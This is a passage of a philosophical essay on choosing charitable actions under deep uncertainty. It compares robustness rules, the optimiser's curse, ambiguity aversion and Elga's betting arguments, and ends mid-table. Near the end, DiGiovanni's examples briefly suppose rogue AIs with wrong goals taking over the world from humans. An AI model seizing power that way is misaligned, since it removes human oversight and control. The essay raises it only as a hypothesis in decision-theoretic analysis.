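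For bed nets, St Jules suggests a hedge that pairs life-saving programmes with family planning, so that the population stays about the same. Suppose the nets have a near benefit of 1 and raise the population, and that this increase is worth either +30 or −30. If a family planning programme has a near benefit of 0.5 and exactly reverses the population change, the total is 1.5 either way. If it reverses only 90 per cent of the change, the total is 4.5 or −1.5. The programme has to match the nets' effect to within 5 per cent to guarantee a good result. If the nets lower the population instead, family planning makes the uncertain effect larger. Even a perfect match would not offset any far effects that don't depend on population size.

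Dividing money among worldviews doesn't remove the uncertainty about whether a grant's long-run effects are good or bad. A funder might buy bed nets because one worldview recommends them and pay for pandemic prevention because another does, and may be right that neither worldview deserves the whole budget. But each recommendation depends on its worldview's assumptions about which effects count and whether they are good or bad. If the funder doubts those assumptions, either grant could still do more harm than good overall, and so could the two together.

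## Whether robustness adds anything to expected value

Someone who maximises expected value can argue that robustness adds nothing. If the robust action has the highest expected value, that is already enough reason to choose it, and if it doesn't, choosing it does less good on average. With equal weights on the four models of the running example, A is worth 6, B 5.5 and C 1.25, so a donor who chooses C for its steadiness gives up 4.75 units of expected value compared with A.

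A clueless donor can reply that nothing justifies the equal weights, and that without a single probability assignment there is no single expected value to give up. But an argument by Leonard Savage suggests that some of these donors have unknowingly committed themselves to a single assignment.

### The measure behind "more"

Robust satisficing favours the action that is good enough on the largest share of the admissible probability assignments. The admissible set usually has infinitely many members, so someone has to decide how to measure a share of it. In the bed-net example, the nets are worth 60p − 29, where p is the credence that the far effect is good and can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The donor could treat equal intervals of p as equally large, but it would be just as natural to use equal intervals of the odds, p/(1 − p), or of the odds against.

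| What the donor spreads evenly | Share of assignments on which the nets do good | Average p | Average expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 54% | 0.500 | +1 |
| Odds that the far effect is good | 73% | 0.555 | +4.3 |
| Odds that the far effect is bad | 34% | 0.445 | −2.3 |

The last two columns show the difficulty that Savage raised. As Mogensen and Thorstad restate his argument, suppose the measure expresses the donor's confidence that each assignment is the one the evidence supports. A rational donor who learned that the right value of p was 0.6 would adopt 0.6. By the rules of probability, the donor's credence now should therefore be the average of the candidates, weighted by confidence in each. The set then reduces to one ordinary probability, which gives the donor a precise expected value. It would also be strange if evidence too poor to support exact probabilities about the future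 could support exact probabilities about those probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that a probability measure applies to a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and the admissible set need not be such a list. The philosopher James Joyce holds that when evidence is vague, our opinions should be equally vague. On that view, the correct response is the whole set rather than any single member. The 54 per cent in the table is then like a share of the vote, which does not measure the chance that the winning side is correct.

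Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this is. People may find the measure appealing only because they tacitly treat it as a probability. Also, analysts who use Robust Decision Making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests they think correct probabilities exist.

The reply fails altogether when an analyst counts futures instead of probability assignments, because exactly one future will happen. It also fails in the running example if exactly one of the four models is right. With the bar just above zero, A passed in two models, B in three and C in four, so if each model has a probability of one quarter, their chances of passing are 50, 75 and 100 per cent. Ranking actions by these chances is the same as maximising expected value for someone who assigns 1 to every pass and 0 to every failure. Three operations researchers, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, acknowledged in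 1972 that their own measure of robustness had this property. A donor who counts models is therefore already weighting them equally and treating a gain of 1 as no worse than a gain of 48. It is hard to see why anyone willing to use those weights would ignore the size of the gains.

Maximin, minimax regret and maximality avoid the argument because they don't measure shares. Their drawback, as earlier sections described, is that one extreme model or assignment can determine the result.

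### The optimiser's curse

The other half of the dilemma assumes that people know which action has the highest expected value. In practice they have only estimates, and Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) showed that choosing the action with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if none of the estimates is biased.

Suppose a donor considers several actions that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate is right on average, but the donor picks the highest, which is probably one with a large positive error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for the average estimate of the action picked:

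| Number of worthless actions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the best-looking one | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.54 |

If estimates are unbiased, the action with the highest estimate will, on average, have an estimate at least as high as its true value. Call this action the favourite, and call the action with the highest true value the best. The favourite's estimate is at least as high as the best action's, and its true value is no higher. So the favourite is overestimated by at least as much as the best action is. The best action's overestimate is zero on average because the estimates are unbiased, so the favourite's average overestimate is at least zero.

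The problem shrinks when the actions differ in true value. If three actions are worth −1, 0 and 1, the donor picks the best 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the average disappointment is 0.07. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a programming error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) Disappointment is also smaller when the estimates share errors, because shared errors raise or lower every estimate together.

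The curse can make a harmful action look beneficial. If ten actions each do 1 unit of harm and the errors are as before, the highest estimate will average −1 + 1.54, or +0.54. There is an 82 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will appear to do good. The curse also favours speculative projects, whose estimates have larger errors. Suppose all ten actions have zero value, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for five of them and 10 for the other five. One of the five poorly measured actions will have the highest estimate about 95 per cent of the time.

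Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink the estimates, as Karnofsky recommends for charities, and then choose the action with the highest adjusted value. Suppose the donor's prior for both A and B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 4 for A's average and 2 for B's. A's average then shrinks from 6 to 3, while B's shrinks only from 5.5 to 4.4. B now has the higher expected value, so a donor who distrusted A's narrow lead was right. The lead's lack of robustness was a sign of a mistake in the first calculation, and it did not give the donor a second goal besides expected value.

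Ben-Haim objects that the remedy requires probability distributions that people often don't have. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method can answer part of the objection, because the analyst infers the prior from the estimates themselves. If ten estimates differ no more than you'd expect from random error, the true values are probably close together, and the analyst should shrink the estimates heavily. The analyst still has to know how large the errors are. Researchers can work that out from the data for a trial of bed nets, but not for an estimate of how the nets affect the next thousand years.

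Ben-Haim would instead use info-gap theory, which here means dividing an action's margin above the lowest acceptable value by the size of its error. If the donor only needs to avoid a loss, A scores 6/4 = 1.5 and B scores 5.5/2 = 2.75. The two tie if the donor requires 5 units, and A scores higher if the requirement is above 5. This method requires the size of the errors but not a prior.

### Simple rules and overfitting

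An expected-value maximiser may also have reason to ignore some of the available information. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, distinguish what to do from how to decide. Someone who obeys voices in their head may happen to make the best investment, but they have still chosen irrationally. A rule of thumb that ignores some information might be a rational way to choose, even for someone who can't tell which action is best.

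Their statistical argument concerns overfitting, which is when a model fits accidents in its data. An analyst predicting how many miles a car will last should consider its make and design. Adding a barely relevant variable, such as the driver's weight, tends to make predictions for new cars worse. The average squared error of a model's predictions has three parts:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

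Bias is a model's tendency to be too high or too low, and variance is how much its predictions would change if the analyst fitted it to different data. A simple model with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 adds 2² + 1 = 5 to the irreducible error. A detailed model with a bias of 1 and a variance of 9 adds 1² + 9 = 10, so the simple model predicts better even though it leaves more out. Models of the far future need many variables and many assumptions that data barely constrain, so their variance is probably high.

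Thorstad and Mogensen favour simple rules for some decisions, but their case for them is weakest for the funders with the most at stake. In their view, someone deciding whether to get up early should think briefly about the near effects, and someone with $500 to give should let a better-equipped organisation decide or roughly compare a few options. They think someone with a billion dollars should build detailed models of the long-run effects of projects meant to influence the far future, and that this would probably improve the decision.

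*Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that the trade-off between bias and variance is irrelevant when the model itself is wrong. That seems too strong, because omitting an important effect creates bias, which the formula includes. But the formula is little help if nobody can estimate the bias. Suppose the bed nets' far effect is +30 or −30. A model of their near effects alone then has a squared bias of 900. A detailed model with a bias of 10 and a variance of 400 would do better, with an expected squared error of 500, but one with the same bias and a variance of 1,000 would do worse, at 1,100. Analysts usually choose between models by testing them on observations they held back, but Thorstad and Mogensen admit that there are no such observations of very long-run effects. A donor may be right to distrust a detailed model of the far future,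 but that is no evidence that the nets' total effect has the same sign as their near effect.

### Disliking ambiguity

Some people would accept the second half of the dilemma and give up some expected value for robustness. The best-known evidence for this preference comes from another of Daniel Ellsberg's puzzles. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this. Preferring the first urn when red wins implies a credence below 50 per cent that a ball from the second is red, and preferring it when black wins implies the same for black. The two credences would then add up to less than 100 per cent, even though the ball must be one colour or the other.

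Economists call this preference for known chances ambiguity aversion. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, represent it with two rounds of averaging. For each probability assignment π, the decision-maker calculates an action's expected utility. They then apply a function φ to each result and average, using their confidence μ in each assignment:

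V(f) = the average, weighted by μ, of φ(expected utility of f under π).

If φ is a straight line, the two rounds merge and the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ curves downwards, variation among the expected utilities makes an action worse. Suppose φ is the square root, and a $100 bet on the second urn is equally likely to have a 40 or a 60 per cent chance of winning. The bet's expected value is then $40 or $60. The average of the square roots of 40 and 60 is about 7.04, the square root of about 49.5, so the gambler values the bet at about $49.50. The gambler would pay about 50 cents to switch to the first urn, where the bet is worth exactly $50.

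This model also limits what Savage's argument can establish, because a donor may have second-order probabilities, and so a single average probability, without having to rank actions by it alone. Klibanoff and colleagues compare a 20 per cent chance in a lottery with a 20 per cent guess that a particular expert is the best informed. The guess rests on much weaker information, so a person might reasonably be more cautious about it.

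One form of φ that they derive is −(1/α)e^(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion to ambiguity. If the donor has equal confidence in the four models of the running example, this form gives the same rankings as Anderson and Zachary's risk-averse utility function: A is best at first, then B, then C as the aversion grows. An α of about 0.0012, which is a very slight aversion, is enough to move the donor from A to B. Unlike maximin expected utility, which is the extreme case, the smooth model separates beliefs from attitudes, so a donor can be very uncertain but only mildly averse to that uncertainty.

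The model does require the donor to supply μ, and a clueless donor may be no more able to supply μ than p. Denti and Pomatto (2022) later gave a foundation for the model and studied the case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That case fits a gambler who can draw from an urn repeatedly, but the far future will happen only once, and the donor won't see it.

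### The sign of one's own difference

An ambiguity-averse donor may be averse to uncertainty about how good the world will be, or to uncertainty about how much difference they make. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that the second kind of aversion conflicts with wanting the world to go well, as does aversion to risk in how much difference one makes.

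Their main example of risk aversion uses a coin toss. The following version changes the numbers so that one action can do harm:

| Option | World's value on heads | World's value on tails | Difference on heads | Difference on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | 11 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Risky | 1 | 12 | −9 | +12 |

A donor who wants above all to avoid doing harm chooses Safe. The world then has an equal chance of being worth 11 or 1, compared with 12 or 1 under Risky. Risky is at least as likely as Safe to bring the world to any given level of value, and more likely for some levels. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should therefore prefer Risky, however much they dislike risk. The donor prefers Safe only because they care which side of the coin goes with which result.

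Rules that require an action to beat doing nothing in every state of the world have this problem, because Safe passes that test and Risky fails it. Rules that compare expected values across probability assignments avoid it here. The coin is known to be fair, so every admissible assignment gives Risky an expected difference of 1.5 and Safe an expected difference of 1. Maximising the expected difference never causes the conflict, because subtracting the expected value of doing nothing from every option does not change their order.

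Aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes can lead to a worse outcome when several people act. In another of the paper's examples, Bussaba and Rochana each bet on one of Ellsberg's two urns. One ball will be drawn from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does slightly more good. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them will win, so together they are certain to do slightly more good than saving 10 lives. But if each dislikes ambiguity about what she herself achieves, both choose the known urn and save exactly 10 lives between them.

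Greaves and colleagues suspect that this kind of aversion explains some common choices in philanthropy. A donor might split $1,000 between two health charities, each with a 50 per cent chance of doing no good in the long run, to lower the chance of achieving nothing. Another might fund global health instead of work on extinction risk because the extinction-risk work will almost certainly make no difference. They add that ambiguity may not favour the health charity, since its long-run effects are also extremely ambiguous.

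Greaves and colleagues don't claim that caring about the difference one makes is always wrong. Someone may believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, or may want their life to have achieved something. Greaves and colleagues find the desire for achievement hard to sustain in a person who thinks benevolence gives life its meaning. The belief about harm is a more serious reason to prefer an action like C, which does good on all four models. But it is a moral objection to doing harm, and it depends on a clear baseline of doing nothing, which the paper grants only for the sake of argument.

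Someone who cares about the world's total value may also have reason to do the opposite of hedging. In the paper's example, Catalina can improve national policy after an election, but only to the extent that she has already built a relationship with the winning party. Befriending both parties would make her own influence certain, but to make the country's future less uncertain, she should put all her effort into the party that would otherwise govern worse. She therefore has to know which party that is. A donor choosing between bed nets and pandemic prevention would similarly have to know which futures would go badly without the grant, and whether the grant would help in those futures or in the others.

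## Whether robustness leads to inconsistent choices

A donor who is willing to give up some expected value for robustness will still want a rule that gives the same recommendation when nothing important has changed. Under several robustness criteria, the recommendation can change because someone has listed a model twice, added an option that the criterion rejects, or measured every action against a different baseline. Other rules permit every choice in a series that ends worse than another series the donor could have chosen.

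Mathematicians and economists began to look for such faults around 1950. In *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND memorandum, Milnor compared criteria by the axioms they satisfied. Leonid Hurwicz had already used axioms to characterise his own rule. He took them from a paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020).

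### Dividing the models

Under one of the usual axioms, listing a model twice shouldn't change the choice. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) list this axiom as "column duplication". Rules that average or count models break it. For example, listing M4 twice, as in the first section, gives B the highest equal-weight average instead of A. The table below shows the averages as the donor adds more copies.

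| Times M4 is listed | A | B | C | Highest average | Best on most models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 1.25 | A | A |
| 2 | −2.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | B | A and C tie |
| 3 | −8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | B | C |
| 4 | −12 | 0.6 | 1.1 | C | C |

The last column shows the domain criterion's choice, which moves from A to C by the third listing. Robust satisficing also counts models, but copies can't change its winner here because, with each of the bars used earlier, the winner passes on every model where a rival passes and on at least one more. Copies can change the result for X and Y from the hedging example, each of which does good on one model and harm on the other. With a bar of zero they tie, and if the donor lists one model twice, the option that does good on that model wins.

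The best reply is that the copies should share the original's weight. If M4 has a weight of a quarter, two versions of it get an eighth each, and A's average is 6 again. That seems right, since a copy adds no evidence. But the donor then needs a reason for giving M4 a quarter, and a clueless donor doesn't have one.

Maximin, minimax regret and maximality don't count models, so adding a copy of a model doesn't change their results, but adding a different model can. If the donor adds a single model on which C is worth −1, no action does better than doing nothing on every model, and maximality permits all four options.

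Immunity to copies also has a price. Suppose a rule has no reason to favour one model over another, and P and Q are the only options:

| Option | First model | Second model | Copy of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With only the first two models, P pays 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and Q does the reverse, so the rule ranks them equally. If copies make no difference, P and Q are still equal when the second model appears twice. Now a new option, R, pays 1 on one version of the second model and 0 on the other two models. P also pays 1 on one model and 0 on the other two, so the rule ranks R and P equally. Q and R should then be equal too, but Q is never worse than R and is better on one model.

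These conditions cannot all hold, and each rule violates a different one. Averaging is not immune to copies. Under maximin, Q and R tie because the worst result of both is 0. Maximality gives no preference between P and Q or between P and R, but it does not rank P as equal to either, so Q can still be preferred to R.

### Changing the menu

B was the best action under minimax regret in the running example. Suppose the donor now learns of an action E, worth 0, 60, 0 and −100 on the four models. E raises the best available result on M2 from 12 to 60, which increases the regret of every other action on that model.

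| Action | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 48 |
| B | 33 | 52 |
| C | 46 | 59 |
| Doing nothing | 48 | 60 |
| E | – | 101 |

Adding E to the list makes the rule switch from B to A, even though the rule rejects E by a wide margin. This violates a condition economists call Sen's α, under which an option chosen from a long list must still be chosen from any shorter list that includes it. The original choice of B also depended on options that the rule rejected. If A and B were the only options, A's largest regret would be 30 and B's would be 33, so the rule would choose A.

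Robust satisficing has the same fault when "good enough" means small regret. If the limit on regret is 10, A and B each meet it on three models, while C and doing nothing each meet it on two. Once E is available, all five options meet it on exactly two, so the rule ranks A and doing nothing equally. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the rule satisfies Sen's condition if the bar for "good enough" stays fixed when the available options change.

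Defenders of regret can reply that adding E makes a real difference, because a donor who chooses B and finds that M2 is right has now missed 52 units instead of 4. This fairly describes how the donor might feel, but it is a poor reason to switch from B to A, since neither has become better or worse. Accepting it would also let an adviser who favours A get A chosen by adding an extreme enough option.

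A donor could avoid the problem by comparing actions only two at a time, so that no third option can interfere. For example, the donor might always prefer the action that is better on more models. But such comparisons can go round in a circle:

| Action | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| K | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| L | 1 | 2 | 3 |

J beats K on two models out of three, K beats L on two, and L beats J on two. A donor who starts with L and gives up 0.1 units for each improvement will move to K, then to J, then back to L, and will be 0.3 units worse off on every model. Rules that score each action separately, such as maximin or a fixed bar, can't produce a cycle.

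### Changing the baseline

C is robustly better than doing nothing, because it does better on all four models, but it does worse than B on three of them. These two claims are consistent. People make a mistake when they shorten the first to "C is robustly good" and then use it to choose between C and B.

The baseline matters even more for some rules. Suppose the donor applies maximin to the difference each action makes. The table gives each option's worst result relative to each of four possible baselines.

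| Baseline | A | B | C | Doing nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −36 | −6 | 1 | 0 | C |
| A | 0 | −33 | −46 | −48 | A |
| B | −30 | 0 | −13 | −15 | B |
| C | −37 | −7 | 0 | −2 | C |

The baseline always scores 0, and another action can score higher only if it beats the baseline on every model. A donor who treats their current grant as the baseline will therefore keep making it, even if it is A, unless another option is better on every model. Two donors with the same models and values could keep funding different things indefinitely because they started with different grants.

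The obvious remedy is to apply maximin to the value of the whole world instead of the difference the donor makes, but then the value of everything else affects the choice. If everything else is worth 100 units more on M4 than on the other models, M4 is no longer the worst case for any action. The worst results become 0 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C, so maximin now selects B instead of C. The TU Delft slides also have an axiom that rules this out, called bonus invariance. They note that maximin and the Hurwicz rule both violate it, as does the midpoint rule discussed earlier.

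Minimax regret passes this test because it ignores the background, meaning whatever all the options share. Maximin fails the test but ignores irrelevant options, which can change minimax regret's ranking, so neither rule gives the donor both properties.

### Two bets on the weather

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga describes two bets that cause trouble for people with imprecise credences. The first, which we can call the dry bet, loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second, the rain bet, wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees $5. Sally, a gambler who cares only about money, knows she will be offered the dry bet and then, a moment later, the rain bet. She will learn nothing about the weather in between.

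If the chance of rain is x, the expected value of the dry bet is 15 − 25x dollars and that of the rain bet is 25x − 10. Someone with a single credence always takes at least one of them, because the dry bet is worth taking when x is below 60 per cent and the rain bet when x is above 40. But suppose Sally's admissible credences run from 10 to 80 per cent. The dry bet is then worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and the rain bet anything from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality permits her to refuse the first and, a moment later, the second. She would then get nothing, when taking both would have guaranteed her $5. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise credences, though he allows that the same evidence might permit more than one precise credence.

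Donors can make the same mistake. A foundation that considers X one year and Y the next may reject both, although funding them together would do good on either model.

One reply is that Sally should choose among four whole policies: take both bets, only the dry one, only the rain one, or neither. Taking both beats taking neither whatever the weather, so maximality rules out taking neither. A commenter in a 2026 EA Forum discussion of *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* made this argument and applied it to charity. Someone who worries that climate policy slows growth, and that growth harms the climate, might support climate policy and growth together while being unsure about either alone.

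Elga objects that once Sally has refused the dry bet, her policy requires her to take the rain bet, which she could have refused if it had been offered by itself. The money at stake is the same in both situations, and money is all she cares about. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

Sally could instead let her earlier choices change her beliefs. Refusing the dry bet makes sense only if the chance of rain is at least 60 per cent, so she might narrow her range to between 60 and 80. The rain bet would then be clearly good. Elga replies that by the same logic, putting on a rain poncho should make her confident of rain and putting on a suede jacket should make her confident of sunshine, though neither is evidence about the weather.

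The plan seems much better than the other way to remember an earlier choice. It requires Sally to treat two similar situations differently, which is odd, but it costs her nothing and can save her $5.

### Looking ahead

Sally may not need a plan if she can predict from her rule what she will do next. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the value of the dry bet depends on whether she will later take the rain bet. If she will, rain leaves her with a $5 gain instead of a $10 loss.

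Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the case of someone who follows maximin expected utility:

| After the dry bet | Lowest expected value if she takes the rain bet | Lowest expected value if she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Taken | $5 | −$5 |
| Refused | −$7.50 | $0 |

Sally can see that she will take the second bet if she takes the first, and refuse it if she refuses the first. Her first decision is between $5 and nothing, so she takes both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the argument does not defeat this rule.

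The rule has another drawback, which Elga mentions: it can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, can be adapted to show this. Someone paints over a fair coin so that Sally can't tell which side is heads, then writes a claim she knows nothing about on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on heads. Before she sees how the coin has landed, Sally's credence in heads is 50 per cent, so a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails is worth $2.50 to her. If she looks and sees the claim face up, the coin has landed heads only if the claim is true, so her credence in heads could now be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The same happens if she sees the denial. Either way she would refuse the bet under the rule, so she should pay up to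 $2.50 not to look.

Mahtani argues more generally that people with imprecise credences can't predict their own bets well enough to look ahead. Someone who saw a jar of sweets briefly can say whether it holds at least 150, but could easily have given the other answer. Choices based on imprecise credences are similarly unstable. She thinks a rule that makes them perfectly predictable misdescribes the people it was meant for. Looking ahead doesn't help with maximality anyway, because that rule lets Sally accept or decline the rain bet whatever she did before.

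### Two draws from an urn

Other philosophers have proposed rules that let Sally combine choices only if a single admissible credence supports the whole combination. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, objects that three such rules, by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, forbid too much. He uses Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, but with a separate draw for each bet. Someone with the usual preferences bets on red rather than black on the first draw, replaces the ball, and bets on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow" on the second.

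No single credence favours both choices. If exactly a third of the balls are black, each choice ties with its alternative, but Bradley thinks a tie at one value is too fragile to justify a stable preference. Rejecting this preference is awkward for supporters of imprecise credences, because the preference is one of their main reasons for wanting such credences.

Maximality over whole policies does better on this test. If each win pays 1 unit, the Ellsberg choices are worth 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, and no other pair of choices is worth more at every possible proportion of black balls. The rule therefore permits them, and it still forbids Sally to refuse both bets. However, Elga's complaint about treating the rain bet differently in two similar situations still applies.

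Some philosophers would let Sally refuse both. Isaac Levi accepted this consequence of his own rule, and Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. They would reject a rule that required her to give up the $5, but not one that permitted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incommensurable. These replies are a good defence of imprecise credences as a description of belief, but they are less helpful as advice to a foundation, which would presumably want a rule against turning down both X and Y.

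### Which rules the charges affect

The table shows which rules can change their choice when someone makes one of three changes that arguably shouldn't matter.

| Rule | Listing a model twice | Adding an option the rule rejects | Adding the same amount to every option on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | Yes | No | No |
| Domain criterion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robust satisficing with a fixed bar | Yes | No | Yes |
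| Maximin | No | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | No |
| Maximality | No | No | No |

Only some rules produce menu dependence and cycles, so a donor can avoid both by choosing another rule. Stating the alternative partly resolves baseline dependence, but maximin and fixed bars depend on the baseline in a deeper way. Maximality avoids all three problems, but it rules out very little and is the rule most vulnerable to Elga's bets. A foundation can reduce that vulnerability by reviewing its grants together, provided it knows which grants it will be offered later. Someone with a precise credence would take at least one of Elga's bets even without knowing what will be offered later.

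The objection that applies to robustness itself is that it depends on which models are included. Even the rules that ignore duplicate models can give different results when someone adds or removes a model, so "good across many models" means little until someone has defended the choice of models. Expected value has the same problem if the donor weights the models equally, and avoids it only when the donor has evidence for the weights.

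## Considerations nobody has thought of

Every rule so far uses only models that someone has written down, and the most important model may be missing. In the running example, C does better than doing nothing on all four models. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some fifth model is right, and splits the other 90 per cent equally among the four. C's expected value is then 1.125 plus a tenth of its value on the fifth model. C would be worse than doing nothing if it lost more than 11.25 on that model. The donor can't check whether the loss is that large, because nobody has thought of the model.

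A commenter on Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, gives the example of gunpowder, which alchemists developed while looking for eternal life. The alchemists presumably never imagined guns, so it is hard to see what probability they could have assigned to the harm guns would do.

### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni argues that because of unawareness, people who care equally about everyone their actions affect have no reason, on those grounds, to prefer any action to any other. His 2026 summary, *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, has three premises:

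1. To justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, you have to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could work through all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no grounds for expecting the idealised self to rank the action higher, lower or equal.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

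The conclusion applies only to impartial comparisons of total consequences. DiGiovanni thinks other values, such as honesty or compassion, can still guide people.

The first premise is less demanding than some critics have assumed, because it doesn't require you to know what the idealised self would think. An idealised self might calculate how a coin will land, but you have equal reason to expect heads and tails, so you can still give each a probability of 50 per cent. The premise does rule out preferring an action just because a rule of thumb favours it, unless you have reason to think the rule tracks total consequences.

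*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares worries of this kind to radical scepticism about the external world. If we had to give up every belief we couldn't prove to a sceptic's satisfaction, we would have almost none left. DiGiovanni answers people who find it obvious that some actions are better by arguing that nobody perceives total consequences directly, and that a judgment about them is only as good as the judgments about particular consequences behind it. This reply seems fair for bed nets, since nobody has observed an effect a thousand years away.

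The second premise concerns hypotheses that cover many different futures. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) uses the hypothesis that an AI with the wrong goals takes over the world. The AI might turn everything it can reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1 per cent of it. Suppose the first future is worth 0 and the second 10. If one admissible assignment gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent and another reverses the probabilities, the hypothesis has an expected value of 2 on the first assignment and 8 on the second. DiGiovanni calculates an action's expected value on every such assignment and compares actions by maximality. Thornley and Vinding, whose proposals are described in an earlier section, dispute what follows when the assignments rank actions differently.

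Some critics say that we have to choose something, so we may as well use our best guess. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to favour one option over another. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, he argues more generally that the case for always having definite beliefs is weak.

One of his two main grounds for the third premise is that we know very little about the catch-all, his name for the possibilities missing from our list. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of possibly conscious AI systems realises that the campaign might win public sympathy for AIs that are trying to take over. It isn't clear how much more pessimistic this person should become about the considerations they still haven't thought of.

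The other reason is that even the possibilities on the list are coarse. An analyst can divide the future into finer categories, but twenty yes-or-no questions already produce more than a million categories, each of which still covers many different futures. DiGiovanni therefore thinks his argument would hold even if we ignored everything nobody has thought of. He claims that there are positive reasons to expect weighty considerations on both sides, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. He denies relying on the mere possibility of a hidden drawback.

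Buhler (2026) points out in *The Train to Arbitraryland* that it is hard to say where understanding becomes too coarse. Buhler thinks a preference is justified in at least some contrived choices. Michael Dickens argues that we trust good forecasters about next year's geopolitics even though next year will be unprecedented in many ways. DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. He considers understanding too coarse when the comparison changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. That is a reasonable test, but people will disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

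### A verdict that survives what we have missed

DiGiovanni calls a verdict robust if it doesn't depend on arbitrary choices about how to allow for considerations we are unaware of. The estimate behind a robust verdict can be imprecise. If every reasonable allowance puts an action's expected value somewhere between 1 and 100, the verdict that it does good is robust. A range of −1 to 2 is narrower, but the verdict isn't robust because the sign depends on which allowance we choose.

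To show that such verdicts often fail, he points to past discoveries that reversed people's view of an action. For example, many people who cared about animals thought it clearly good to persuade others to eat less beef. Then they learned that people might eat chicken and fish instead, which could make many more animals suffer.

Ben West, who questioned DiGiovanni in the AMA, wasn't convinced. West remembered reading about the beef problem in a 2007 essay and thought people had known about the risk but misjudged it. In West's experience, effective altruists' discussions have mostly become more precise since 2016 and have turned up few new considerations. DiGiovanni answered that people were only coarsely aware of these risks and gave them too little weight because they hadn't pictured in detail how things would go wrong.

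This answer makes the record hard to use as evidence, because nearly any misjudged risk could count as coarse awareness. But ten years without a reversal are also weak evidence about the next thousand, and West agreed that a lack of past reversals doesn't rule out future ones.

### Two ways for a good plan to fail

DiGiovanni credits Anni Leskelä with distinguishing two kinds of robustness. An action has outcome robustness if the result it aims at would be good, whatever else is true. It has implementation robustness if the attempt will bring about that result without side effects that outweigh it.

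PlayPumps had a good aim but failed on implementation. Bed nets do better at achieving their aim, since trials show that they prevent malaria. The doubts are about whether a change in population would be good and what else the nets might affect.

In DiGiovanni's toy case, there are three possible long-run futures: one shaped by benevolent humans, one by rogue AIs that have taken power from humans, and one by malevolent humans. The benevolent future is better than the rogue one, and the rogue one is better than the malevolent one. An intervention moves 10 per cent of probability from the rogue future to the benevolent one, but also moves 1 per cent from the rogue future to the malevolent one. The change in expected value is

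0.10 × (benevolent − rogue) − 0.01 × (rogue − malevolent).

Call the first difference the gain and the second the loss. With invented ranges of 1 to 10 for the gain and 5 to 200 for the loss, the total runs from −1.9 to +0.95:

| | Loss of 5 | Loss of 200 |
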